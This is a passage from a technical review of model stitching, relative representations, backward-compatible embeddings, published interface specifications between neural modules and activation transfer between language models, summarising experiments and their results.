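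Grant's tasks are mostly simple, and the chosen coordinates may include irrelevant information. The exchange may also create unnatural signals of its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tested three common ways of altering activations, including the search technique that Grant's method extends. All three pushed the network's states away from their natural distribution, even when the network behaved as intended. Grant's test also measures only a signal's effects after the join. If a colour-based and a shape-based classifier always give the same answers, the test might well find matching coordinates in both, whereas the artificial images of Athanasiadis and colleagues are designed to expose such a difference.

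### What a stitch still measures

The accuracy of the joined network is the right measure for an engineer who wants a working classifier, provided that the test images resemble those it will be used on. The shared vision systems and the pooled hospital networks do not depend on the two halves having the same features. This resemblance between test images and real ones matters because a sender that relies on background colour will pass every test in which the colour matches the content, but fail on images where it does not.

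A successful stitch also shows that the sender's representation contains the information the task needs, in a form that a small map can deliver to the receiver. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) treats this usable information as what stitching measures. The information can be usable in only one direction. The paper tested many pairs of representations, found that some stitched much better one way than the other, and concludes that two representations should be called functionally similar only if they stitch well in both directions.

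A failed stitch can be more informative than a successful one. If even task loss matching, which can exploit the receiver, can't make a join work, Balogh and Jelasity regard the failure as sound evidence that the representations are functionally different. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) gives this some theoretical support by deriving a bound on the stitching error from kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA. Close alignment implies a small error for the best stitching layer, so a large error for that layer rules out close alignment. But it is hard to know whether training has found the best layer. Smith and colleagues suspect that some of their own failed joins only needed longer training, and the self-stitching control that Mai and colleagues used is an easy way to look for such failures.

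## Shared coordinates that remove the need for pairwise fitting

Connecting each of n senders to each of m receivers takes n × m stitching layers. For 20 senders and 20 receivers, that means 400 training runs, and one more sender adds another 20. If every module converts its signals to or from one common space, only n + m conversions are needed, which is 40 in this example, and each new module adds one. Some methods need no fitted conversions, but they require modules trained to use the common space.

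### Describing an input by its angles to anchors

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, built a common space out of example inputs. They choose k inputs, called anchors, and run them through the network. If e(x) is the network's ordinary representation of an input x, its relative representation is

r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(a_k))),

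where a₁, …, a_k are the anchors and cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖) is cosine similarity. Another network computes its own r(x) from the same anchors in the same order. The conversion has no weights to fit, but the receiver must learn its task from relative representations, so an existing module trained on ordinary vectors won't do.

Rotation drops out because it preserves lengths and dot products. If Q is a rotation or reflection matrix, then QᵀQ is the identity, so (Qu)·(Qv) = uᵀQᵀQv = u·v. Suppose that a network represents a photograph as (3, 4) and two anchors as (1, 0) and (0, 2). The table shows what happens if another network's vectors are the same except for one systematic change:

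| Change to every vector | Photograph | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | Relative representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| Rotate by 90° and double the length | (−8, 6) | (0, 2) | (−4, 0) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| Add 1 to the first number | (4, 4) | (2, 0) | (1, 2) | (0.71, 0.95) |
| Double the second number | (3, 8) | (1, 0) | (0, 4) | (0.35, 0.94) |

Moschella and colleagues acknowledge the problem with shifts and rely on the normalisation steps in many networks to centre the vectors. Uneven stretching is harder to rule out, because ReLU networks allow unit-by-unit rescaling, which changes the angles between vectors.

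The main test used autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses an image into a short vector (here 500 numbers) and a decoder reconstructs the image from it. Moschella and colleagues trained them from five random seeds, with 500 anchors for the relative versions, and joined encoders to decoders from other runs without any fitting. These are the mean squared errors of the reconstructions, in the paper's units:

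| Dataset | Ordinary, intact | Ordinary, joined | Relative, intact | Relative, joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.66 | 97.79 | 1.18 | 2.83 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.57 | 120.54 | 3.59 | 6.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.94 | 86.74 | 2.83 | 5.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.13 | 97.17 | 3.50 | 18.03 |

Relative representations made the error of the joined networks 5 to 35 times lower. The paper describes this as up to two orders of magnitude, which its own figures don't support. The method also made the intact autoencoders worse, raising their average error from 1.58 to 2.78. Classifiers lost much less, 0.15 points on CIFAR-10 and about 2 on CIFAR-100.

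Joining different architectures worked less well. Moschella and colleagues trained classifiers on the relative representations of four pretrained image models, then tested each classifier on representations from the other three. On ImageNet, the F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) was 73 to 82 when a classifier used the model it was trained on and 31 to 62 when it used a different one. On the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, the ranges were 80 to 92 and 53 to 85.

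The anchors limit what information can pass between modules. A single anchor, or one anchor repeated, reduces every input to one number. If there are fewer anchors than dimensions, different vectors can have identical cosines to all of them. The biggest losses in the image experiment fit this pattern, since they occurred with the classifier trained on the only model with more dimensions than anchors. Adding anchors steadily improved accuracy when the encoder was frozen, but sometimes made training unstable when it wasn't. The choice of anchors mattered less. In a test on word vectors, random anchors did about as well as deliberately spread-out ones, though anchors drawn from only the 1,000 most frequent words did somewhat worse.

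Cosine similarity also discards each vector's length, which some receivers need.

The anchors can be different inputs as long as they correspond. Moschella and colleagues trained a classifier to judge English product reviews, then replaced its English encoder with encoders for other languages, using translated reviews as anchors. The F1 score was 90 for English, 83 for Spanish, 78 for French and 66 for Japanese. With ordinary vectors, the F1 scores for the three other languages were only 44 to 54.

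Moschella (2024), in *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, identifies two remaining obstacles. The kind of transformation that relates two spaces may be unknown, and few corresponding inputs may be available as anchors.

### Translating between models that already exist

Most available models were never trained on relative representations. For these, Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, use the anchors to calculate a map from the sender's space directly to the receiver's:

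1. Run corresponding anchors through both models.
2. If one model's vectors are shorter, pad them with zeros.
3. Rescale each coordinate to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the anchors.
4. Calculate the map, undo the receiver's rescaling, and pass the result to the original receiver.

This is direct matching with a small set of examples. The best linear map and the best rotation both have the exact solutions given earlier for stitching layers. Only the affine version, which can also shift the vectors, needed gradient descent. Maiorca and colleagues tested the method on frozen image and text encoders. These are average accuracies over all the combinations they tried with a simple linear classifier as the receiver:

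| Dataset | Original pair | No conversion | Relative | Best rotation | Affine map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 95% | 16% | 80% | 93% | 92% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes (images) | 76% | 7% | 30% | 71% | 68% |
| TREC (questions) | 87% | 20% | 36% | 79% | 82% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia text) | 78% | 7% | 16% | 66% | 66% |

A rotation was nearly enough to align the image encoders, so stretching may be less of a problem there than it could be in theory. Translation probably did better than relative representations on text partly because it can keep the vectors' lengths, which seem to carry information in text models. For autoencoders, affine maps matched the receiver's vectors slightly better than rotations did, and Maiorca and colleagues conclude that those spaces differ by more than a rotation. The classification tests joined a finished encoder to a classifier trained on another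 encoder's output, which is easier than joining two networks in the middle.

Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, classifies alignment methods by whether they convert each space independently or fit a map between two spaces. Fitting maps between pairs again requires n × m maps, although each is now quick to calculate. Translating everything through one model's space would reduce the count to n + m, but every signal would then pick up the errors of two maps, and longer chains would be worse. Biondi, Pernici and colleagues (2024), in *Stationary Representations*, point out that if each version of a model has a map only to the next, every update lengthens the chain that old vectors must pass through.

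### Training a new model to fit an old one

Compatibility has a precise definition in image search. A search system stores a vector for every image in its collection, called the gallery. It converts each query image into a vector and returns the gallery images with the nearest vectors. A better model produces query vectors that don't fit the stored ones, and recomputing the gallery vectors, known as backfilling, can mean reprocessing billions of images.

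Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, call a new model φₙ compatible with an old model φₒ if, for every pair of images x and y,

d(φₙ(x), φₒ(y)) ≤ d(φₒ(x), φₒ(y)) when x and y belong to the same class, and

d(φₙ(x), φₒ(y)) ≥ d(φₒ(x), φₒ(y)) when they belong to different classes,

where d is distance. In other words, replacing the old query vector with the new one must never move it away from its own class or towards another. Checking every pair is impractical for a large gallery, so in practice they require only

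M(φₙ, φₒ) > M(φₒ, φₒ),

where M is search accuracy, with the first model used for queries and the second for the gallery. This is a weaker test, because accuracy can rise overall while many individual pairs get worse.

Their method, backward-compatible training, keeps the old model's final classifier, wₒ, and freezes it. The new model must work with both its own classifier wₙ and the old one, by minimising

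L(wₙ, φₙ) + λL(wₒ, φₙ),

where L is the classification loss and λ sets how much the old classifier counts. For people whom the old model never saw in training, one version fills in the missing classifier weights with the average of the old model's vectors for that person.

Shen and colleagues tested this on face recognition. The old model had trained on half of the people in a set of 59,000 celebrities, and the new one on all of them. The table gives the share of people correctly identified at a false-alarm rate of 1%:

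| Model for queries | Model for gallery | Identified |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 59.3% |
| New, trained independently | Old | 0.0% |
| New, trained to copy the old vectors | Old | 0.5% |
| New, backward-compatible | Old | 70.7% |
| New, backward-compatible | Same model | 74.4% |
| New, trained independently | Same model | 76.9% |

The last two rows show that compatibility lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The basic version, without the filled-in weights, lowered it by 3.0. A third model, trained to be compatible with only the second, was also compatible with the first. It searched the first model's gallery better than the first model did (36.1% against 22.6%).

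The method sometimes failed. Adding a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, to the new model's output cut accuracy on the old gallery to 17.7%. Changing the type of classification loss between versions worked in one case but failed in another, where accuracy on the old gallery was 45.5% with the new model and 54.2% with the old one.

A new model that must fit old vectors also has to accommodate their flaws. *Metric Compatible Training for Online Backfilling in Large-Scale Retrieval* (2023) argues that this makes the new model's vectors worse at distinguishing classes. The alternative is to train the new model without this constraint and convert the stored vectors to its space. *FastFill* (2023) reports that such a learned conversion beat backward-compatible training by about 10% on ImageNet before any images had been reprocessed. Converting a stored vector takes much less computation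 than reprocessing its image, but the owner must convert the whole gallery at every update.

### Components that share a training task

Gygli and colleagues wanted parts that fit without conversion even when the networks have different tasks. While training their two image classifiers, they attached the same small auxiliary module to both front halves. In one version, this module predicted whether the image had been rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. In another, it distinguished the nine classes that the two datasets share. Each front half therefore had to produce signals that the shared module could use, which also helped the other network's back half use them.

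Combining both auxiliary tasks with identical starting weights raised accuracy after the swap from 10.6% to 76.7%, compared with 85.6% for intact networks. Accuracy on the original tasks didn't fall. The networks can also be trained one after the other, with the second trained against the frozen auxiliary module, which gave 72.7% accuracy after the swap.

When the two networks started from different pretrained weights instead of different random ones, accuracy after the swap fell from 50.1% to 19.7% with the rotation task and from 65.8% to 52.3% with the shared classes. Developers who fine-tune existing models may therefore gain less from this method than those who train from scratch.

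Gygli and colleagues also tested their proposal to share one back half across several devices. They trained three front halves with different architectures on five CIFAR-10 classes, then retrained the shared back half on all ten, using only one of the front halves. The retrained back half scored 91.7% and 91.6% when attached to the other two, compared with 94.6% and 93.3% for networks trained separately.

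### Targets fixed before training

Developers can choose a convention in advance instead of inheriting one from an older model. In an ordinary classifier, the last layer learns a direction for each class, and training pulls the representations of that class towards it. *CoReS* (2021) fixes these directions so that they point to the corners of a regular geometric figure, and reserves some corners for future classes.

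The later work uses the regular simplex, which generalises the equilateral triangle. It has K corners in K − 1 dimensions, all equally far apart, and the cosine between any two is −1/(K − 1). Models that assign the same classes to the same corners should put each class in the same place, even if their developers never see one another's models. Representations that keep their place across updates are called stationary.

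Biondi and colleagues examined in 2024 whether fixed corners guarantee Shen's criterion. They treated each class as a ball of points around its corner and assumed that the ball shrinks when the model improves. Under this assumption, the same-class inequality holds on average, but the different-class inequality doesn't, because shrinking a ball also reduces its points' average distance to points in other balls. The paper proves only that fixed corners give the best available approximation to the criterion.

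Biondi, Pernici and colleagues (2026), in *A Stationary (and Therefore Compatible) Representation is All You Need*, proved that both inequalities hold on average if one compares directions by cosine instead. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that all vectors have length 1 and that each model spreads a class symmetrically around its corner w. The average vector is then mw, where m is closer to 1 for a tighter class. Write mₒ for the old model and mₙ for the new one. The average cosines are as follows:

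| Pair of images | Old vector with old vector | New vector with old vector |
|---|---|---|
| Same class | mₒ² | mₙmₒ |
| Different classes | −mₒ²/(K − 1) | −mₙmₒ/(K − 1) |

If the new model's classes are tighter than the old model's, mₙ is larger than mₒ, and the new vector is closer to its own class and further from the others. The criterion requires this for every pair, but the theorem establishes it only on average. The theorem also assumes that each update makes the classes tighter, which a bad update might not do.

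The experiments are a harder test because the search images come from classes the models never trained on. Biondi and colleagues trained a model on a few classes and added the rest in 30 steps, keeping a few old images per class. They counted the pairs of versions in which the newer model searched the older one's gallery better than the older model did. Their best method adds a second loss, which ties each version's vectors to the previous version's vectors for the same images.

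| Dataset | Fixed corners, new loss | Fixed corners, earlier loss | Backward-compatible training, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 49% | 34% | 1% |
| TinyImageNet | 77% | 2% | under 1% |
| CUB (birds) | 60% | 55% | 8% |

The 2% on TinyImageNet shows that fixed corners alone are not always enough. The new loss accounted for most of the improvement there, and computing it requires access to the previous model. In another test, Biondi and colleagues twice replaced the model with a better one trained from scratch. Their method passed in 65% of pairs, compared with 21% for the version with the earlier loss and at most 1% for every other method.

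After one update on the bird photographs, average search accuracy was 41.6% with fixed corners and 46.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. After 30 updates, fixed corners did better, at 42.0% against 38.5%, because the fine-tuned model's vectors had drifted away from those in the old galleries. Fixed corners also need long vectors. To reserve room for 22,000 classes in a test on faces, Biondi and colleagues used vectors of 21,999 numbers, whereas the competing methods used 768.

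### What the developers have to share

| Method | What they must share | What must be trained for it | Fitting for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative representations | Corresponding anchors, in order | Receivers | None |
| Latent translation | Corresponding anchors, and both models' vectors for them | Nothing | One calculated map |
| Backward-compatible training | The old model's classifier, and suitable training images | The new model | None, but each new model targets an old one |
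| Reusable components | An auxiliary module or starting weights | Both networks | None |
| Fixed targets | The corners and the class assigned to each | Every model | None, though the best version also uses the previous model |

Anchors and fixed corners are the easiest to share for developers who don't want to reveal their models, because both can be published before training. Anchors suit tasks without a fixed list of classes, but the receiver still depends on each new sender arranging its inputs at similar angles. Fixed corners give a sender a definite target, but someone has to record which corner belongs to each class. Biondi and colleagues avoided giving two classes the same corner by numbering the pretraining classes from one end of the list and the fine-tuning classes from the other.

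Bagheri treats compatible features and fixed targets as possible ways to implement a published interface, because neither a list of anchors nor a set of corners fully specifies what a signal may carry or what a receiver must do with it. The interface's specification must also include this information.

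## Specifying an interface before the modules are trained

An interface specification is a published statement of what a signal passed between modules means, which signals are valid and what the receiver must do with them. Developers can train modules to meet it without seeing one another's models, as with the fixed class corners of Biondi and colleagues.

### Data types for neural signals

Castillo-Bolado, Guerra-Artal and Hernández-Tejera (2021) proposed an early version of the idea in *Design and independent training of composable and reusable neural modules*. They argued that a module's inputs and outputs should depend on a shared specification, which they called a neural data type, and not on how the module was built. The module's design guarantees the type's hard constraints, for example with a last step that squeezes every number into the range 0 to 1. The soft constraints describe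 which patterns of numbers are plausible, and training can only encourage the module to meet them.

Castillo-Bolado and colleagues specified an interface in advance for a network that answers questions about photographs. Its Find module produces a map of where something is, and two other modules, Describe and Measure, work out an answer from that map. Find's map could originally contain any positive number, and the network combined maps by multiplying them. If two maps both contain a 5 at the same spot, the product is 25, and a third map with a 5 there makes it 125, far outside the range the next module was trained on. The researchers limited the values to between 0 and 1 and took the smaller value instead of multiplying, so the result also stays between 0 and 1.

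Nobody has labels for Find's maps, so Find was trained separately with a small temporary network attached to turn its map into an answer. The two were trained together, and the temporary network was then discarded.

The whole system scored 54.87% when all the modules trained together, 54.49% when they trained separately, and 56.66% when the separately trained modules also had data types. The last gain may not be due to data types alone, because the redesign also changed other things, including how the network used the question. A better comparison used CLEVR, a collection of artificial scenes with questions that take up to 22 steps to answer. Two versions of a network differed only in their interfaces, and both trained on questions of at most five steps. On longer questions, the version with data types consistently made fewer errors. But the modules in that experiment had trained together,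 and in the photograph experiment, Describe and Measure learned from the stored outputs of one Find module, so neither experiment tested whether a receiver would work with a sender other than the one it trained with.

### What a specification contains

Bagheri tests exactly that. The specification comes first, developers train modules against it, and frozen modules then exchange signals with no fitting between them. A specification of this kind has four parts:

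- **The signal space**, such as all lists of four real numbers.
- **The boundary**, meaning the point in the computation where the exchange happens.
- **Meaning and validity**, which determine what each signal stands for and which signals a sender may emit.
- **Obligations**, which cover what senders must produce and what further computations receivers must support.

In Bagheri's experiments a signal passes through two conversions:

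sender's internal state → exporter → public signal → importer → receiver's internal state.

The exporter is a fixed, published function, the same for every network whose internal state has the same shape. The importer is private, and each receiver learns its own during training, without reference to any particular sender. Because the exporter can't adapt, the sender has to learn internal states that the exporter turns into signals with the right meaning. Most of the experiments encourage this by minimising

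L = L_task + λL_anchor,

where L_task is the usual loss on the network's own task. L_anchor is the semantic term: it penalises signals that a fixed public decoder would read wrongly. The number λ sets how much this counts. Developers may use some other training method, as long as the resulting module meets the specification.

### How two separate requirements give a correct whole

Suppose a sender has to work out a number s from 0 to 3. The receiver later gets another number c and must output F(s, c) = (s + c) mod 4, the remainder after dividing the sum by 4. The specification assigns each s a set Z_s of valid signals. For example, Z₂ might contain every list of four numbers whose third entry is the largest by at least 1.

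Bagheri defines two kinds of conformance:

- **Producer conformance:** for every permitted input, the sender emits a signal in Z_s, where s is the correct state for that input.
- **Strong consumer conformance:** for every s, every signal in Z_s and every permitted c, the receiver outputs F(s, c).

Now join any conforming sender to any conforming receiver. The sender's signal lies in Z_s, and the receiver outputs F(s, c) for everything in Z_s, so the joined system is correct. The proof is two lines long and needs no facts about the particular pair. As with a shared coordinate space, n senders and m receivers need only n + m separate proofs of conformance to cover every combination. (Engineers have more general rules for deriving a system's properties from those of its parts.)

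The requirement is difficult because it applies to every signal, and Z₂ in the example contains infinitely many, so no finite set of trials covers them. The sets also have to be consistent. If one signal belonged to both Z₀ and Z₁, it would require two different outputs, and no receiver could conform. Bagheri states that the theorem doesn't show that training ever produces conforming modules, or that anyone could check whether it had.

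### The substitution test and its score

What an experimenter can do is try some signals. In the substitution test, Bagheri runs a receiver on an input, replaces its own signal at the boundary with a sender's, and lets the receiver finish. To score the result, he compares three probabilities that the receiver gives to the correct answer: p_clean with its own normal signal, p_corr when its input has been altered to point to a wrong answer, and p_patch with the sender's signal. The recovery is

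ρ = (p_patch − p_corr) / (p_clean − p_corr).

If p_clean is 0.95, p_corr is 0.15 and p_patch is 0.79, then ρ = 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.8. The foreign signal therefore restores 80% of the difference that a good signal makes.

The receiver might have got some of this recovery from its other inputs. As a control, Bagheri repeats the test with the signal the sender emits for the altered input. If p_patch is now 0.19, the recovery is 0.05, and the remaining 0.75 comes from information in the sender's signal. The score becomes unstable when the receiver's own gap is small. With a gap of 0.02, a change of 0.01 in p_patch moves the score by 0.5.

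For tasks with numerical answers, recovery instead means 1 − Σ(ŷ − y)² / Σy², where ŷ is the receiver's answer and y the correct one. A perfect receiver scores 1, and one that always answers zero scores 0.

The test also revealed a mistake in where to put the boundary. Bagheri had taken the signal from the second block of two-block networks. In a four-block network, even returning the second block's signal to the same network gave an average recovery of only 0.685, and 0.190 in the worst case. Taking the signal from the final block fixed the problem. A specification therefore has to define the boundary by its role in the computation, because the second block has a different role in different networks.

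### Shared size is not shared meaning

Of the eight lookup networks described at the start, all perfect on their own task, four had trained with the semantic term. These are the results of every kind of exchange between them, where guessing gives 25%:

| Sender | Receiver | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | Task only | 35.65% |
| Task only | Shared meaning | 21.06% |
| Shared meaning | Task only | 15.39% |
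| Shared meaning | Shared meaning | 100% |

In the third row, a receiver that had learned a private convention could not use a signal that anyone could decode with the public decoder, so both sides have to follow the specification.

On a related task, Bagheri found that passing everything through four numbers and a common exporter was not enough without the semantic term. With only that term removed, the networks still did their own task, but recovery was 0.246 with a good foreign signal and 0.251 with a corrupted one, so the signal contributed nothing. With the term included, recovery was 0.976 with a good signal and 0.007 with a corrupted one. Replacing the exporter with one that mixed all the coordinates did no harm, so the particular coordinates didn't matter.

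*What Makes a Latent Space Shared?* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for human movement data. The study trained one encoder and decoder with a separate small adapter for each data format. Even when two adapters received identical recordings, a search for the nearest vector found the matching recording only 5.9% to 17.7% of the time. A linear conversion fitted afterwards raised this above 99.6%. In another setting, where one format described joint rotations, training with 64 matched pairs of recordings gave 88% to 90% without a conversion, but decoding through the wrong adapter was still much worse than through the right one. The networks were trained jointly, which should have made agreement easier, yet they still needed explicit examples of what should match.

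Specified interfaces are no better than fitted connections at moving information. Bagheri also fitted a small nonlinear adapter to each pair of finished networks, and the difference in recovery between good and corrupted signals was 0.966, compared with 0.968 for the specified interface. Fitting an adapter requires access to both networks, which a developer working from a specification doesn't need. Bagheri credits direct exchange itself to earlier work by Gygli and colleagues.

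### A receiver that has to finish the job

A weakness of the lookup experiment is that the semantic term trained the four numbers to encode the answer itself. The sender had already done the task, and the receiver only had to read off the result.

Bagheri ruled this out with a two-stage task. The sender sees two numbers, s and r₁, and computes m = (s + r₁) mod 4. The receiver gets r₂ only after the sender has emitted its signal, and must answer (m + r₂) mod 4. If s is 3 and r₁ is 2, then m is 1, and the answer could be 0, 1, 2 or 3 depending on r₂, so a sender that transmitted a guess at the final answer would be right a quarter of the time. Across 2,450 ordered pairs of networks, recovery was 0.838 with good signals and 0.049 with corrupted ones. The receivers were therefore combining the foreign signal with r₂, which is the kind of computation a module in the middle of a larger system would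 have to do.

In a harder version with a small memory, the sender stored four facts in a signal of four 16-number vectors before the question arrived. Each fact was a key with four numbers attached. Bagheri trained 30 networks, then another 30 under the same specification with no access to the earlier ones. When the earlier networks exchanged signals, the mean squared error was 0.0085, compared with 0.2995 when the sender's version of the relevant fact had been altered. Exchanges between the old and new groups gave almost exactly the same improvement over the altered-fact condition.

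In the appendix, receivers trained on the facts written out plainly, as 12 numbers each, had an error of about 0.0003, nearly 30 times lower than with learned signals. Bagheri accepts that an ordinary data format may be the better choice when people can write out everything the signal must contain. Learned signals are most useful for content that nobody can write out, but the meaning of that content is also the hardest to specify.

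### Image networks, and a swap that helps in one direction

The experiments on photographs used CIFAR-100 and two architectures, ResNet and ConvNeXt. The sender turns a photograph into a signal of 128 numbers. The receiver then gets a separate query vector and must calculate a number from the signal and the query.

In the larger study, Bagheri exchanged signals between ten ResNets and ten ConvNeXts trained later, giving 100 pairs in each direction. Compared with the answer calculated directly from the meaning of the sender's signal, average recovery was 0.021 lower from ResNet to ConvNeXt and 0.019 lower in reverse. Both differences were within the limit of 0.03 set beforehand. The limit applied to the average, and at least one pair slightly exceeded it.

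This establishes that the receivers made good use of what they got. It doesn't establish that replacing a sender is harmless, because the yardstick gets worse along with the signal. A smaller study, with four networks of each kind, compared foreign signals with the receiver's own:

| Receiver | Recovery with its own signal | With the other architecture's signal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.485 | 0.361 | −0.123 |
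| ResNet | 0.388 | 0.473 | +0.085 |

The score changed in the same direction in all 16 pairs of each kind. In both rows, the score after the swap is close to the sending architecture's score without a swap. ConvNeXt signals score 0.485 in a ConvNeXt and 0.473 in a ResNet, while ResNet signals score 0.388 in a ResNet and 0.361 in a ConvNeXt. The simplest reading is that the ConvNeXts produced better signals and that the receivers used whatever signals they were given about equally well. Bagheri cautions that the experiment can't separate signal quality from receiver sensitivity. Either way, a replacement module can pass the interface tests and still make the system worse.

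### Information that the specification omits

Bagheri tested what happens to information that a task needs but the specification leaves out. The networks received four independent facts, each with four possible values. The sender had to emit its signal before a question about one of the facts arrived, so the signal had to contain all four. The semantic term covered only some of the facts.

| Facts specified | Accuracy on specified facts | Accuracy on unspecified facts |
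|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.248 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.960 | 0.248 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.953 | 0.256 |
| All 4 | 0.992 | – |

Agreement on three facts did not produce agreement on the fourth, omitted fact, although every network could answer questions about it from its own signals. A simple classifier trained on one network's signals read the omitted fact almost perfectly from that network's signals, but fell to chance (0.25) on another network's. The result held in four separate groups of networks, with different facts omitted.

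The lesson for engineers is that an interface should specify everything the receiver needs. The result is more worrying for an auditor, because the signal carried the omitted fact all along, which is leakage. The only sign of it in the exchange tests was that modules that had not been trained together couldn't decode the fact. Two modules that shared a private convention could have decoded it easily.

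### Signals that decode alike

A decoder that reads 12 numbers from a vector of 16 must ignore some directions. For example, if a public decoder reads only the first entry of a two-number signal, it gives the same output for (1, 0.2) and (1, −5), but a receiver that also uses the second entry may respond to them differently.

Bagheri tested this with the memory networks by splitting each vector into the part the decoder reads and the part it ignores. The ignored part accounted for only about 1.5% of the vector's squared length. Replacing it with the ignored part of another sender's signal for the same fact made no detectable difference. Deleting it raised the error from 0.0085 to 0.0153, and replacing it with random numbers of the same size raised the error to 0.0266, although the decoded meaning barely changed in either case. The receivers had come to depend on a regularity in the senders'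 signals that the semantic term did not require.

Nobody can tell whether these receivers conformed, because the specification had no complete test of which signals are valid. They failed to conform if the altered signals were valid, but not otherwise. The hand-made signals described earlier raise the same problem. Strong consumer conformance can't be checked until a specification includes a validity test that someone can run.

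### How much weight the experiments can bear

The framework and all of these experiments come from one author. The lookup networks have 2,816 weights each, and even the image task is far smaller than anything in commercial use. Bagheri chose the architecture for one lookup study after a more general one had failed on unfamiliar inputs, so the perfect score in that study is weak evidence about other designs.

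The evaluation plan for the larger image study also changed. Bagheri finalized it after looking at one pair of networks but before training the 20 networks that count toward the results. Earlier research on the project had already used some of the test photographs. The paper reports all of this and doesn't present the study as an independent test.

No experiment used signals designed to mislead a receiver or carry hidden information. The directions that the decoder ignores would be an obvious place to hide information. The paper's template for a working standard includes rejecting malformed signals and incompatible versions, but nobody has built it.

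Bagheri also did not test what happens when an interface has to change. In *Portable Semantics, Private Dialects* (Marincat, 2026), groups of language-model modules learned to exchange signals, and one group's inherited interface interfered with later learning. Resetting only the parts that read and wrote the signals raised accuracy from 0.169 to 0.857. This result comes from a single trained model on a small task, but it suggests that keeping a bad interface can be worse than starting again.

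### Agreeing only on an address

An interface can also specify much less. *CIIR* (Kim and Wallraven, 2026) connects datasets through ten numbered addresses, each holding a vector of 128 numbers. An item's class within its own dataset determines its address. Address 3 can therefore hold a handwritten 3, a type of clothing, a spoken digit or a hand sign, and these need not have anything in common.

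Kim and Wallraven first trained a decoder for each of four datasets and froze it, then trained one shared encoder against all four. To check that the vectors themselves identified the address, they trained new receivers to produce a picture or a spectrogram from the vector without a label. A separate classifier recognised the right class in 94.7% of the outputs. When they substituted a vector from another address, the output switched to that address equally often.

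They then attached a fifth dataset, photographs of house numbers, without changing the existing modules. A handwritten digit led to a house number showing the same digit 90.2% of the time, and the reverse worked 82.3% of the time. However, very little information crosses the interface. A small network picks one of the ten addresses, and the system passes on a fixed average vector for that address, so everything particular to the original image is lost.

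Those average vectors came from handwritten digits. The receiver for handwritten digits produced the right class for all ten, the clothing receiver for eight, the spoken-digit receiver for four and the hand-sign receiver for one, which is no better than chance. When Kim and Wallraven used pairs of addresses to encode 100 classes, the receivers decoded 100%, 64%, 16% and 1% of the codes correctly. All four receivers had the same list of addresses, but the agreement didn't specify what a vector at an address should look like. Each receiver had learned to decode only the vectors from its own dataset.

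## Passing activations between language models

Most language models follow no published interface specification, so researchers who pass activations between them must work with the conventions each model learned in training. They can often read information from another model's activations, but have found it much harder to continue a computation from them.

### What makes language models harder to join

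An image classifier gives one answer per photograph, whereas a language model splits text into tokens, computes a vector for each token at every layer, and generates new text one token at a time. In a transformer, attention lets later tokens use the vectors of earlier ones. Joining two language models in the middle therefore means converting a sequence of vectors that grows with each new token.

Models with different tokenizers split the same text differently. If one model has a single token for "unfair" and another has "un" and "fair", the second has a vector after "un" and the first does not. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) avoids this by comparing vectors only at points where a token ends in every model.

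The first token needs special treatment. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Piepereit found that the first token's activation could be so large, regardless of the text, that activations averaged over all tokens had a cosine similarity of nearly 1 for any two words. Replacing the first token's vector ruined everything the model generated afterwards.

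Mismatched scale also causes trouble. Zhang and Xin trained their map on vectors scaled to length 1. Its output vectors averaged about 0.85 in length, while the receiver's own vectors averaged 68.7.

Each generated token also becomes part of the input for the next, so an error at the join can compound over a long answer.

### Reading another model's features

Many researchers describe a language model's representations in terms of features, which are directions in the vector space that stand for something, such as "this text is in French". To find them, they train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each representation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. Training a sparse autoencoder for every new model takes a lot of compute.

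Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved sparse autoencoders between smaller and larger models of the same family. They fitted one affine map from the small model to the large one and another back, using direct matching and a penalty that encourages the two maps to undo each other. To use the small model's autoencoder on the large model, one maps the large model's vector down, applies the autoencoder, and maps the result up. Because the maps are affine, these steps merge into a new autoencoder with the weights

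W′_enc = P↓W_enc and W′_dec = W_decP↑,

where P↓ and P↑ are the matrices of the two maps, and the offsets change in a similar way.

The new autoencoder was clearly worse than one trained on the large model, partly because it can only detect features in a subspace no larger than the small model's activation space. For Pythia models with 70 million and 160 million parameters, starting training from it still cut the computation needed to explain about 90% of the variance by 30% to 50%. Probes trained on the small model and used on the large model without retraining worked about as well as probes trained on the large model.

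Chen and colleagues also transferred steering vectors, which push a model's activations in a chosen direction to change its behaviour. Vectors that change the language of the answer worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others. Features tied to sentence structure, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while those tied to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly.

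Kim and colleagues extended this kind of reuse to models from different developers. Their interface is a common space of 3,072 numbers, built as follows:

1. Choose four source models (versions of Llama, Qwen, SmolLM2 and Falcon). Run the same text through each and take the last token's vector halfway up, with its statistics standardised.
2. Give each model a linear adapter for writing to the common space and another for reading from it. All the models also share two small networks, one for each direction.
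3. Train the adapters and shared networks to minimise L_self + L_cross + 0.1·L_match. L_self is the error when a model's vector goes into the common space and back to the same model, and L_cross is the error when it comes out as another model's vector. L_match brings the models' common-space vectors for the same text together and pushes those for different texts apart.
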